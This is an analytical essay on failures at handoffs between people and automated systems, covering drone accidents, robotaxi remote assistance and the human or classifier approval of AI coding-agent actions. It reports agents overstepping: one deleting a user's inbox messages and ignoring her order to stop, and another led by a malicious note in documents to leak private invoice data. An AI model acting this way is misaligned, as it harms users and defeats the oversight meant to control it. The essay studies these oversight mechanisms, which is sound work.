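Mishap counts are even harder to interpret without flight hours. Air Force Times' *Number of Air Force drone-related mishaps has remained steady since 2011* (2018) found 271 mishaps of Classes A to C between fiscal 2011 and 2017, an average of about 39 a year with no clear trend. The Reaper fleet flew most of its first 1.38 million hours during those years, so the mishap rate could have fallen while the count stayed steady.

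*Impact of Remotely Piloted Aircraft Type on Operations* (Tvaryanas and Maupin, 2013) avoided some of these problems by comparing two aircraft that Air Force crews flew from the same type of control station. It analyzed 88 human-factors mishaps, 69 involving Predators and 19 involving Reapers. The type of aircraft made no detectable difference to the kinds of errors people made, but problems with the station and other technology around the crew made errors of judgment and perception more likely. With only 19 Reaper mishaps, the study could have missed a moderate difference between the aircraft. It didn't compare levels of autonomy, but it suggests that a better control station could prevent errors without changing how much the aircraft does by itself.

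### Automatic landing

A direct test of fuller autonomy would compare one aircraft's mishap rate before and after it received automatic landing. The US military argued about automatic landing in 2009, when the Army was using it and Air Force pilots were still landing Predators by hand. In the Army's system, a computer on the ground used radar to guide the Shadow and the larger Sky Warrior (GCN, 2009). *Air Force Defends Against Criticism On Drone Losses* (Malenic) reports that John Young, the Pentagon's departing head of weapons buying, criticized the Air Force for not adding automatic landing to all its Predators.

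The Air Force had found another way to reduce accidents, by sending crews overseas to land its Predators. Pilots had been landing them from the United States, and the delay in sending their commands was a leading contributor to landing accidents. Air & Space Forces Magazine defended the Air Force, saying that it had made great progress with this change. It added that no automatic landing system was available for the Predator, since the one on the Global Hawk was too heavy.

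This is evidence against simply preferring fewer handoffs. A local crew launched the aircraft, handed it to a distant crew, then took it back to land. The arrangement added handoffs but gave each part of the flight to the people best placed to do it. It also had risks. The Reaper that stalled over Nevada in 2016 had just passed from a launch crew to a mission crew.

The Reaper's record is also a reason not to give automatic landing too much credit. The aircraft's cumulative mishap rate had fallen by more than two-thirds by 2017. Bernard, in *489th ATKS utilizes new MQ-9 Capability*, reports that the first attack squadron in its wing to use automatic takeoff and landing began in August 2021, and that only a test squadron had used them in Air Combat Command before then. Something else, such as experience, training or more reliable parts, must have produced most of the improvement.

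Automatic landing hasn't eliminated serious accidents either. The Army's Gray Eagle, formerly called the Sky Warrior, had 54 mishaps from 2011 to 2017, and 35 of them were Class A, the most serious category, according to Army Times. Without flight hours, we can't tell whether its record was better or worse than that of aircraft that pilots landed by hand. The Reaper's manufacturer told FlightGlobal that automation reduces the chance of human error during takeoff and landing, when most mishaps occur. That is plausible, but the company has a commercial interest in the claim because it sells the system.

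The Air Force may eventually have better evidence. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *MQ-9 Pilots Learn To Take Off and Land Via Satellite* explains that the Reaper's autopilot can now do the work of the local launch and landing crew, while a distant crew monitors it for safety. This removes two handoffs from a flight. If the Reaper's accident rate changed soon afterward, the cause would be easier to identify than when comparing different aircraft, though changes in training or missions could also affect the rate.

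### How strongly failures cluster at handoffs

Whether accidents cluster at handoffs depends on how much of a flight the handoffs take up. If a is the share of accidents that happen during handoffs and t is the share of flight time, the risk per hour during handoffs, relative to the rest of the flight, is:

(a ÷ t) ÷ [(1 − a) ÷ (1 − t)]

Williams describes at least four handoff accidents among the 68 accidents involving the Hunter, Shadow and Predator, or about 6 percent. If handoffs took up 1 percent of flight time, about seven minutes of a 12-hour flight, their hourly accident rate would be roughly six times that of the rest of the flight. If they took up 6 percent, the two rates would be about the same. The 1 percent figure is a guess, and some accident records were only a sentence long, so they may have left out other handoffs.

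The mishaps of the Hunter with its autopilot off and the Reaper over Nevada are better evidence for the third premise than those of the Altair and the Predator B near Nogales. The Hunter and Reaper crews were making routine transfers, and each aircraft was under control before the handoff. The Altair and Predator B crews switched consoles because a console had already failed.

Still, going by Williams's descriptions, removing every handoff would have prevented only about 6 percent of the 68 accidents, even if it caused no new ones. Failures of the aircraft's own equipment, not counting the Shadow's landing system, contributed to 31 of the accidents, or 46 percent.

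## When driverless cars ask people for help

In the military records, crews usually planned a handoff in advance or made one because a console had failed. A driverless taxi starts many of its handoffs itself, sending a question to a remote employee when its software has low confidence in how to proceed. The employee hasn't been following the trip and has to judge the scene quickly from what the car sends. AI agents also stop to ask people questions, so these handoffs are a useful test of whether failures cluster at handoffs in general.

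### Remote assistance and remote driving

A remote assistant responds to a vehicle's request or gives it advice while the vehicle keeps driving itself, whereas a remote driver steers the vehicle and controls its speed. Senator Edward J. Markey asked seven US companies about both practices in February 2026.

Aurora, which makes driverless trucks, allows only remote assistance. *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026) states that staff can suggest how to handle something like an unusual road closure, but the truck follows the suggestion only if it finds a safe way to do so. If nobody answers, the truck is supposed to make a safe maneuver by itself, such as pulling off the freeway.

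Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, described its process in a letter to Markey. When a car encounters an ambiguous situation, it sends a request, and software assigns it to an available human agent with the right training. The agent replies within seconds on average, then becomes available for other requests. The car keeps working on the question while it waits, and it can reject the reply. Some requests are as simple as checking whether the cabin is clean, while others involve finding a path around an obstacle. At Motional, another robotaxi company, the car often stops and proposes a plan for the human agent to approve or change, much as a coding agent does when each step needs approval.

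Tesla also allows remote driving, which it described in its letter to Markey as a last resort for rare cases. An operator can take control only when the car is moving at 2 mph or less, and can then drive it at up to 10 mph. Waymo has a tool that lets an agent prompt a stopped car to move onto the shoulder of a fast road at 2 mph, but the company said in February that nobody had used it outside training.

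Transmission delays matter more for remote driving than for advice. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) gives a median one-way delay of about 150 milliseconds to its US centers and 250 milliseconds to those abroad. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report from Senator Edward J. Markey's office, cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. At 10 mph, a car travels about 1.3 meters in that time. The same delay matters little to a stopped car waiting for advice, because the person takes several seconds to answer anyway.

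### How often cars ask

All seven companies refused to tell Markey how often their remote staff step in. May Mobility called the figure confidential and said numbers from different companies weren't comparable. Waymo said its count of requests would reveal little about its cars' performance, because the cars resolve the vast majority of requests before an agent answers. It also said requests per mile had fallen substantially, but didn't give the rate.

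Waymo's staffing gives only a loose upper limit on how often its cars get help. In February 2026 it had about 70 agents on duty at any time for 3,000 vehicles, or one for every 43 cars, and the fleet drove more than 4 million miles a week. If every agent gave 30-second answers nonstop, they could handle about 1.4 million requests a week, or one for every three miles of driving. The real number is presumably much lower, but we can't tell from staffing alone whether a car gets an answer every ten miles or every thousand.

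Motional didn't disclose how many requests for help its cars made, but it did describe how those requests had changed. In 2022, about 90 percent of its remote interactions helped cars get around unusual stationary obstacles. By 2026, that share had fallen to about 6 percent because the cars had become better at changing lanes and avoiding obstacles. The company said remote assistance had never contributed to a crash or near miss.

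### The San Francisco power cut

On December 20, 2025, a power cut affected nearly a third of San Francisco and turned off traffic lights across the city. Waymo designs its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, but a car may ask a remote agent to confirm its choice. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* reports that the company's cars got through more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but that requests for confirmation spiked. The agents couldn't keep up, and some cars waited so long for answers that they added to the congestion.

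Robotaxis stood at blocked intersections with their hazard lights blinking. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) describes tow trucks removing them for hours. Mayor Daniel Lurie said he called Waymo's chief executive after hearing that the cars were blocking some emergency vehicles. Waymo suspended its service that evening, told the cars to pull over and park, and returned them to their depots in waves.

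Several experts initially suspected that the cars had lost their cellular connection, but Waymo mentioned only the backlog in its later explanation. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the legal scholar Smith says the cars may have rejected the advice they received, or Waymo may have had a poor system for sorting and assigning requests when there were too many. Smith also says that a car that waits for help in a live traffic lane, where a human driver would not, arguably belongs at Level 3 rather than Level 4, which would mean it depends on a person more than its official level suggests.

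Waymo said that it had introduced the confirmation checks during its early deployment "out of an abundance of caution", and that they had worked in smaller outages. After the December backlog, it made its cars less dependent on people by sending them more information about regional power cuts, so that they could cross dark intersections more decisively.

This is unusually direct evidence that making a system check with a person as a precaution can make it more erratic. The cars had a workable rule for dark signals, and waiting for permission to follow it caused some of the trouble. However, the account comes from the company, which hasn't said how many requests the cars sent, how long they waited or how often an agent stopped a car from making a mistake. If the checks prevented even a few collisions at those 7,000 signals, they might have been worth the traffic jams.

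### How a backlog grows

Queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, explains why a modest increase in requests can cause long delays. Suppose one operator answers requests in the order they arrive. Requests arrive at random, an average of λ per hour, and the operator can answer an average of μ per hour. Some answers take much longer than others. The load, λ ÷ μ, is the share of time the operator is busy.

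At 80 percent load, a new request finds an average of four others ahead of it, including the one the operator is answering. At 95 percent, it finds 19. Adding the time for its own answer gives the mean time from asking to being answered:

mean time = 1 ÷ (μ − λ)

This is 5 average answer times at 80 percent load and 20 at 95 percent. Under the model's usual assumption that both the gaps between requests and the answer times follow an exponential distribution, the standard deviation of the total time equals its mean. For an operator who takes 30 seconds per answer on average, the results are:

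| Load | Requests per hour | Mean time to an answer | One request in 20 takes longer than |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60 | 1 minute | 3 minutes |
| 80% | 96 | 2.5 minutes | 7.5 minutes |
| 90% | 108 | 5 minutes | 15 minutes |
| 95% | 114 | 10 minutes | 30 minutes |

A 19 percent increase in requests, from 96 an hour (80 percent load) to 114 (95 percent load), makes the average wait four times as long. Each wait also becomes harder to predict. The average squared error from always forecasting the mean is 16 times as large at the higher load.

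Waits are much shorter when many operators share one queue. With 70 operators at 95 percent load, under the same assumptions, the mean time to an answer is about 35 seconds instead of 10 minutes, because an operator usually becomes free almost immediately. A large pool can therefore run close to its limit without long delays, as long as requests arrive independently.

But if requests arrive 25 percent faster than the operators can answer them, the wait for a new request grows by 15 minutes for every hour this continues, whether there is one operator or 70. A larger pool can handle more requests before waits start to grow, but a power cut makes hundreds of cars send similar requests at the same time. Waymo's pool is also smaller in practice than its headcount suggests, because agents can answer only the kinds of requests they have trained for.

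The model leaves out two opposing effects. Cars that resolve their own questions shorten the line, but a stopped car can block others, which may then need help too. Smith suggests that a badly managed line could make delays escalate beyond what the staff shortage alone would cause.

The line for help also makes cars that would otherwise act independently affect one another. If a car follows its own rule at a traffic light that is out, a driver behind it can roughly predict when it will move by watching the intersection. But if the car waits for confirmation, the delay depends on how many other cars are requesting help elsewhere in the city, which the driver can't see.

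### A wrong answer in Austin

A quick answer can also cause a failure. At about 7:55 a.m. on January 12, 2026, a school bus in Austin, Texas, stopped to pick up students, with its red lights flashing and stop arms extended. Texas law required traffic in both directions to stop. An empty Waymo coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop.

According to the National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the Waymo car then sent remote assistance the prompt "is this a school bus with active signals?" A human agent in Novi, Michigan, replied "No". The car drove past the bus while its stop arms were still out. Five other vehicles also passed the bus illegally, including one that had been behind the Waymo, but there was no crash.

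All the companies assured Senator Edward J. Markey that their vehicles would ignore dangerous advice, but his office thinks this case casts doubt on that. The assurance is more believable when the car can check the advice itself. For example, it can refuse to follow a suggested path if its sensors detect a cyclist there. But if it can't tell whether a bus has its signals on and asks a person, it has little basis for rejecting the answer.

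The handoff apparently turned a correct stop into a violation, as we would expect from the second and third premises of the argument against frequent handoffs. But the car might have driven on even without the remote agent's answer. Waymo had already told regulators in December 2025 that it was recalling 3,067 vehicles to fix a defect in the cars' own software that could make them pass a stopped school bus after slowing down or stopping for it.

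Austin's school district documented 19 school bus violations, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026), and Atlanta's public schools recorded six more. In one of the Austin cases, a car stopped briefly and then drove on while a student was crossing the street. The NTSB describes a wrong answer from remote staff only for the January 12 incident, so it is unclear how many of the others involved one. Without that number, we can't tell whether the software or the people answering its questions caused more of the violations.

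The software update doesn't seem to have solved the problem immediately. Waymo said it had finished installing the update by mid-November 2025, about two months before the agent in Michigan gave the wrong answer. In November 2026, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety, began examining whether the update had worked in 2,895 Waymo vehicles, noting that most of the reported incidents had happened after it. St-Pierre (2026) reports in *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* that Waymo says it has received no school bus citations since March 2026. The NTSB had not yet determined the probable cause when it published its account that month.

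### Tesla's remote-driving crashes

Tesla's reports to NHTSA include crashes in which a remote operator was driving. Electrek's *Tesla remote operator crashed a ‘Robotaxi’ in Houston, NHTSA data shows* describes three of them.

| Date and city | Why the operator took over | What happened | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025, Austin | The car wouldn't move forward | The operator drove up a curb into a metal fence | 8 mph |
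| January 2026, Austin | A safety monitor asked for help with navigation | The operator hit a temporary barricade at a construction site | 9 mph |
| May 2026, Houston | The car had stopped on a dead-end street | The operator drove onto a grassy slope and hit a hidden tree stump | 2 mph |

In both Austin crashes, the car carried a safety monitor, an employee who watches the road from inside the car, and no passengers, according to Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis*. The Houston crash caused only property damage. Tesla's 10 mph cap probably helped keep such crashes minor. The cap is like a scope limit, but it restricts the person instead of the machine.

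*Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), a newsletter article critical of Tesla, counted five remote-driving crashes in federal data through September 2026. In four of them, the car had stopped or couldn't continue before the operator took control. The fifth report gave no reason for the takeover. Motorhead also found no crashes with a remote operator driving in more than 2,700 reports from Waymo and the robotaxi company Zoox. This is expected for Waymo because it doesn't use remote drivers.

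Companies don't file crash reports about successful remote interventions, so Electrek's observation that every intervention in the reports ended in a collision is true by definition. Tesla hasn't disclosed how many times its operators have driven cars remotely, so nobody outside the company can calculate a failure rate.

The available numbers do support a weaker conclusion, that Tesla's robotaxis almost certainly crash more often per mile when people drive them remotely than during the rest of the fleet's driving. Remote driving was involved in about 12 percent of the 43 Tesla robotaxi crashes that Motorhead counted. To be no riskier per mile, it would have to make up about 12 percent of the fleet's miles. That is unlikely, because Tesla uses remote driving only as a last resort and limits it to 10 mph.

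This doesn't show that the operators drove worse than the software would have. They took over on a dead-end street or beside a construction site, often after the software had failed to find a way forward. The fair comparison would be with other options for the same stuck cars, such as waiting for an employee to come and move them. Waiting avoids a remote-driving crash but leaves the car in the way. An employee at the wheel would also have had a better view of the fence.

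### Crash rates with and without a supervisor

Comparing fleets by crash rate avoids having to decide what caused each crash. Tesla's robotaxis allow a rough comparison because they ran with safety monitors until January 22, 2026, when part of the fleet began running without them. *By Tesla’s own math, it reveals that its robotaxis are 4x worse* (Gioino, 2026) gives the crash figures for the early service in Austin, and Motorhead gives those for the driverless cars.

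| Fleet | Who supervised | What the figure counts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla robotaxis in Austin, to mid-January 2026 | A monitor in the car | 14 crashes of any severity | One per 57,000 miles |
| Tesla driverless robotaxis, to September 2026 | Nobody in the car; remote staff on request | 24 crashes of any severity | One per roughly 83,000 miles |
| Waymo robotaxis, first 127 million miles | Nobody in the car; remote staff on request | Crashes causing serious injury or worse | About 90% fewer than human drivers |
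| Tesla customers' cars using driver assistance, third quarter of 2025 | The driver | Crashes by Tesla's own count | One per 6.36 million miles |

The driverless Teslas crashed less often per mile than the monitored ones, but the difference is small enough to be due to chance. With only 14 and 24 crashes, the monitored rate could plausibly be anywhere from about three-quarters of the driverless rate to nearly three times as high. The monitored cars' mileage is an estimate, and Tesla also changed its software and expanded to new cities. The driverless fleet had nine crashes in August and six in September, after averaging three a month from May to July, though it may also have been driving more. Many of the crashes in both groups were probably other drivers' fault. Electrek concluded from Tesla's crash descriptions that most of the crashes reported by May happened because inattentive drivers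 rear-ended or sideswiped the robotaxis.

The crash rates of Tesla's two supervised fleets differed by a factor of more than a hundred, a gap that reflects how crashes were counted more than how the cars were supervised. The robotaxi count includes bumps at 1 or 2 mph, which ordinary drivers seldom report. Customers can also choose where to use driver assistance, and more than half of their miles with it are on highways, where driving is simpler. Motorhead accuses Tesla of understating crashes in its own safety reports.

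Waymo's low rate of serious crashes is evidence against a strong version of the third premise. Its cars can ask people for help, and the combined system still injures far fewer people than human drivers do in the same areas. This doesn't show whether the system would be safer if the cars asked for help more or less often, because Waymo hasn't published a comparison.

Crash rates also leave out many failures that make a car hard to predict. Waymo's recall filing on school buses reported no collisions, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*, and the cars that stood still in San Francisco would barely change an injury count. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, November 30, 2026) reported that Waymo had recalled all 4,488 of its vehicles because some had driven into closed freeway lanes or failed to stay stopped when police signaled by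 hand. Asking a person in time might have prevented some of these errors, but only if the car had detected its own uncertainty.

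## When people approve an AI agent's actions one by one

A coding agent that needs approval for each step may ask its user for it dozens or hundreds of times a day. Unlike a driver or a remote assistant, the user gave the agent its task and can take as long as they like to answer, because the agent waits. If people decide badly at these handoffs too, the second premise of the argument against frequent handoffs applies well beyond emergencies.

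### How a permission prompt works

A language model can't run a command by itself. It writes a request to use a tool, and the program around it decides whether to carry out the request. In Manual mode, Claude Code first compares the request with the user's rules and with a built-in list of safe actions, such as reading a file. If these neither allow nor block the request, the program shows it to the user, who can approve it, refuse it, or tell the program not to ask about such requests again.

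The program enforces the approval prompt, so the prompt is more dependable than an instruction telling the agent to ask first. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) describes a safety researcher who told an agent to confirm before acting. The agent began deleting messages from her inbox anyway and didn't stop when she told it to.

The number of approval prompts depends on the agent's other restrictions. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, can work freely inside a sandbox and needs approval only to act outside it. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an example based on OpenAI's own use, in which 720 of 10,000 actions, or about one in 14, would still have interrupted the user.

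Approval prompts often contain little information. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), most prompts in commercial products show a raw command on a single line. In an example from *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), a command to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it allows whatever the script contains. The same paper examined 290 reports about how agents handled files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. Uninformative prompts contributed to 31, and in 80 the user had let the agent act without prompts.

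A command can also look harmless to a reviewer who doesn't know what came before it. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who wants an agent to send an auditor only the totals from some invoices. A malicious note among the documents leads the agent to copy the raw invoice data into a report, which the agent later asks to send to the auditor. The user has approved the recipient and the file name is unremarkable, so the approval prompt doesn't show that the report contains data the user wanted to keep private.

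### Why attention falls as prompts repeat

Approval fatigue is the tendency to stop paying close attention to prompts after approving many of them. Even a well-rested person has a reason to skim, because most prompts are harmless. In an experiment by Hossain and colleagues, people took a median of 16 seconds to answer a bare prompt and 33 seconds to answer one that included the evidence. If one prompt in 1,000 is dangerous, a user who spends the extra 17 seconds on every prompt would read for almost five more hours per dangerous command, and might still approve it.

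*Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 18 software practitioners and a survey of 115 others. Of the 107 survey respondents who answered questions about permissions, about 48 percent said they read requests carefully, 34 percent that they skim them, and 21 percent that they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that the prompts defeat the purpose of working faster, "because every 10 seconds I have to click something".

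People's attention falls more for some requests than for others. In the same survey, 77 percent said they look harder at requests to write or delete something or to gain higher privileges, and 64 percent said the same about unexpected requests. The answers are self-reported, so respondents may have overstated how carefully they read.

Anthropic reported in August 2026 that Claude Code users approve 97 percent of permission prompts but reject 39 percent of plans. The company sees this as a sign that many users approve commands by reflex. But a high approval rate doesn't prove inattention, since a perfect reviewer would also approve 97 percent of prompts if 97 percent were fine. OpenAI's automated reviewer approves about 99 percent of requests. Users may also reject a safe plan because they prefer another approach. A better test of attention is to plant a command that any careful person would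 refuse.

### The study of 1,053 testers

Anthropic ran such a test with 1,053 paid professional testers, hired through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in an environment built for the study and knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behavior. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it didn't run anything dangerous. Anthropic also tested auto mode's classifier on the same commands.

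The testers stopped 143 of the commands, or 13.6 percent, the catch rate used in the earlier calculation. The classifier stopped 937, or 89 percent. It blocked 800 commands that a tester approved, and testers refused six that it allowed. The other numbers below are calculated from these by subtraction.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
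| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

In this test, a human reviewer and the classifier together would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6 percent, only slightly more than the classifier stopped alone.

Testers caught about 17 percent of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts. The classifier's catch rate stayed flat. By the earlier calculation, a 17 percent catch rate makes review worthwhile only if handoffs cause errors less than about once in 590 steps. At 5 percent, the limit is once in 2,000 steps.

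Approval fatigue could explain this decline, but each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the early and late results come from different people. Testers who had already answered 50 prompts may have been the fastest clickers. Fatigue also can't be the whole explanation, because testers approved about five in six dangerous commands even early on.

The results also warrant caution because Anthropic sells Claude Code and was using them to justify a new default. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had no data of their own to lose and may not have known which files mattered. A programmer protecting a live database might read more carefully. But the testers knew they were being evaluated, which could have made them more careful than usual. The programmer Simon Willison accepted that constantly asking for confirmation doesn't produce safe behavior, but pointed out that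 11 percent of the commands would still get past auto mode. He also wanted more independent confirmation of Anthropic's safety claims.

The study compares two kinds of check. An agent with no check would have run all 1,053 commands, so even these testers were better than no reviewer, unless the prompts caused enough errors to cancel the benefit. The study didn't measure such errors. It supports giving an agent more autonomy when a good automated check replaces a tired reviewer, but it doesn't show that an unchecked agent is safer than one with a human reviewer.

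### Better catch rates in other experiments

Yan's independent study found that people can do much better. The study had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. The day's tasks required 11 of these, and the other seven were overreach, meaning they went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages. The 34 participants who had to approve or block each action blocked 59.6 percent of the overreach.

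Several differences from Anthropic's study could explain this. More than a third of the actions in Yan's study were overreach, while Anthropic's testers saw one dangerous command in a whole session. Yan's prompts also described each action in plain language. Participants finished in about 11 minutes on average, so they had little time to get tired.

Reducing the number of prompts didn't help, however. For a second group, a model allowed eight of the actions and passed the other ten, including all the overreach, to the participants. They blocked 53.9 percent of the overreach. People in a third group wrote rules, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action. They saw 10.9 prompts on average instead of 18, but blocked only about 40 percent of the overreach. They chose "ask" for 81 percent of their rules, and then approved two-thirds of the overreach they were asked about.

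If people approved bad actions only because of the number of prompts, the groups with fewer prompts should have done better. But the sessions may have been too short for fatigue to matter much. Yan also added participants to the third group without random assignment, so that group may have differed in other ways.

Hossain and colleagues tested whether people approve unsafe actions because they lack information. They gave 80 volunteers 12 requests each, half of which broke the user's original instructions. Each volunteer saw one of four kinds of prompt.

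| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests refused | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 8.3% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the action as well | 43.3% | 10.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| The user's instructions and a log of earlier steps as well | 32.5% | 12.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same information, organized around the action's consequences | 24.2% | 14.2% | 33.2 seconds |

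The most informative prompts more than halved the share of unsafe requests that people approved. Most of the improvement came from adding information. The effect of reorganizing it is uncertain and could plausibly range from about 20 percentage points fewer unsafe approvals to about 4 points more. These prompts took twice as long to answer as the short description, and participants found them more demanding. Each person saw only 12 requests, so the experiment can't show whether people would still read such prompts carefully after seeing dozens of them.

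### Whether approval makes the outcome harder to predict

If a person approves every action, the agent does what it would have done alone, only more slowly, so it is no more erratic. A person who pays some attention is harder to predict than one who approves everything.

In Yan's first group, for example, 12 people let the assistant permanently delete an old timesheet and 22 refused. A forecaster who knew how often people approved each of the seven overreach actions would still have an average squared error of 0.20 when predicting individual decisions, compared with 0.25 for always predicting a 50% chance of approval. The testers in Anthropic's study were more predictable than Yan's participants, with an error of 0.12, but much worse at preventing harm, because they nearly always approved the dangerous command.

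This complicates the argument against frequent handoffs. Approval fatigue mainly casts doubt on whether approving each step prevents much harm. The results are less predictable when reviewers are attentive enough to stop a good share of that harm.

Needless refusals could also disrupt an agent's work. In Yan's first group, people refused about 6 percent of the actions that the task required, and volunteers in Hossain and colleagues' experiment refused between 8 and 14 percent of legitimate requests. But both experiments contained many bad requests, which may have made people suspicious. Claude Code users reject only 3 percent of all permission prompts, so needless refusals can't be more common than that in ordinary use. Many of them probably cause little disruption, since the agent can often try something else.

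### Harm in real sessions

Anthropic also looked at real Claude Code sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety system had flagged for review, using only accounts that had agreed to share their data. A model graded each session on how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the harmful action. On the ten-point severity scale, a 7 meant damage like deleting rows from a company's live database.

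In 6.3 percent of the flagged sessions with manual approval, the agent did something at least that harmful without an explicit request, compared with 2.4 percent in auto mode. The rate was also higher with manual approval at every other severity level the company tested.

This is weaker evidence than the experiment because nobody randomly assigned sessions to a mode. Users might have kept manual approval for their riskiest work, for example. Anthropic's selection of sessions could also have produced the gap. Suppose each mode had 10,000 sessions, ten of which caused serious harm. If the safety system flagged 159 manual sessions and 417 auto mode sessions, including all the harmful ones, the rates of serious harm among flagged sessions would be 6.3 and 2.4 percent, even though the two modes were equally safe. The actual numbers of flagged sessions may not differ like this, but the published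 percentages aren't enough to rule that out.

People using manual approval may also have let some actions run without review. By June 2026, half of active command-line users had written a rule that let some shell commands run without a prompt, and many of these rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. Sixty-two percent had at some point bypassed permissions or told Claude Code to stop asking about shell commands. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission prompts bypassed altogether.

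Trębacz and colleagues report similar behavior at OpenAI, where a sizable minority of staff let Codex run any command beginning with "python", even though such a command can start almost any program. They also say frustrated users switch to a mode with full access.

Frequent prompts can therefore lead people to turn them off. A company that requires step approval might believe that its employees review every command when many commands run without review. It would then be wrong about how its agents are operating, much like a pilot who is wrong about the autopilot's mode. An administrator could prevent this by locking the setting, but employees might then approve more commands carelessly.

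Anthropic's comparison left out the sessions with prompts bypassed, which could have shown how often an agent causes serious harm with neither kind of check. Sessions on every plan now start in auto mode, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), so many of those who still review commands by hand have presumably chosen to. They may be unusually careful, which could bias the comparison if it were repeated now.

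### Ambiguous requests

The classifier catches 89 percent of clearly dangerous commands, but it does worse when the danger depends on what the user meant. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports a test of an earlier version on 52 real actions in which an agent had gone beyond its instructions. The classifier missed 17 percent, though with so few cases the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9 to 30 percent. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it.

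Researchers at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology and ETH Zurich tested auto mode on harder cases in *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026). Their benchmark, AmPermBench, has 128 tasks in which the user's goal is clear but the limits of what the agent may do are not. They judged 253 actions individually and found that auto mode missed about four in five of those that went too far. They say this doesn't contradict Anthropic's much lower figure because the two tests used very different kinds of tasks.

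The benchmark shows that a classifier's catch rate, like a person's, depends heavily on the conditions. Anthropic has strengthened the classifier since Ji and colleagues published their results in April 2026. After an outside company, Apollo Research, attacked it with artificial examples, Anthropic made changes that reduced its miss rate on those attacks from 12 to 7 percent. The attacks differed from the benchmark's ambiguous tasks, so the improvement may not carry over to the benchmark.

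People didn't review the actions in AmPermBench, so it can't show whether they would have done better. A user has the advantage over a classifier of knowing what they meant. If a programmer asks an agent to clean up old branches (separate lines of work on the same code), only the programmer may know whether that includes branches that colleagues are using. Anthropic says auto mode is arguably a step backward for someone who reviews every action carefully, and still advises users to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

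### From approving to watching

Users tend to approve fewer individual actions as they gain experience. In its February 2026 study of Claude Code, Anthropic found that people with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20 percent of sessions. The share rose to more than 40 percent among people with 750 sessions. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 percent of turns compared with 5 percent for people with around ten sessions.

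Anthropic thinks experienced users switch from approving each action to watching the agent and stepping in when necessary. It argues that requiring approval for every action would add friction without necessarily making agents safer. Between August and December 2025, the company's own staff went from intervening an average of 5.4 times per session to 3.3, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled.

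These trends have other possible explanations. Manual approval was the default at the time, so some people may have taken a while to change the setting. Experienced users may also give the agent harder tasks that need more correction, as Anthropic acknowledges. The models also improved during the period, so the higher success rate among staff doesn't show that intervening less helped. And people who watch the agent instead of approving each action may interrupt it too late, for example after it has deleted something.

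In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied how well people supervise an agent. They built websites with 16 deceptive designs, such as pre-ticked boxes and confusing data-sharing questions. Each of 22 participants did eight tasks alone and watched recordings of OpenAI's Operator agent doing the other eight. They could pause the recording, let it continue to show approval, or skip ahead to show disagreement.

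People avoided ten of the designs more often when watching the agent than when working alone. For example, 80 percent of those watching the agent avoided pre-ticked boxes, compared with 33 percent of those working alone. People did equally well either way on four designs, and worse with the agent on two. Much of the benefit came from people stopping the task when the agent did something unexpected, often without noticing the deception.

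Watching the agent narrowed people's attention to what it was doing. They reported noticing no deception 66 percent of the time, compared with 59 percent when they worked alone. Some never looked at the products the agent hadn't chosen. Eight said they switched between the agent's written plan and its actions on the screen, and often missed some of the actions as a result.

In separate tests without a supervisor, Operator avoided 11 of the designs by itself and stopped to ask its user about the other five. People watching the recordings avoided those 11 at least 91 percent of the time, but avoided the other five only 54 percent of the time on average. So most failures involved the designs where the agent relied on a person. But these designs were also the hardest for people working alone, who avoided them only 33 percent of the time. As with the stuck robotaxis, the agent asked for help when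 the problem was difficult, and having that help was better than having none.

### Redesigning review for people

In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) conclude instead from approval fatigue that developers should redesign the work to help the supervisor. They argue that people supervise agents badly because developers have designed the work around the agent. They also share Bainbridge's concern that the problem gets worse over time as people's skills fade.

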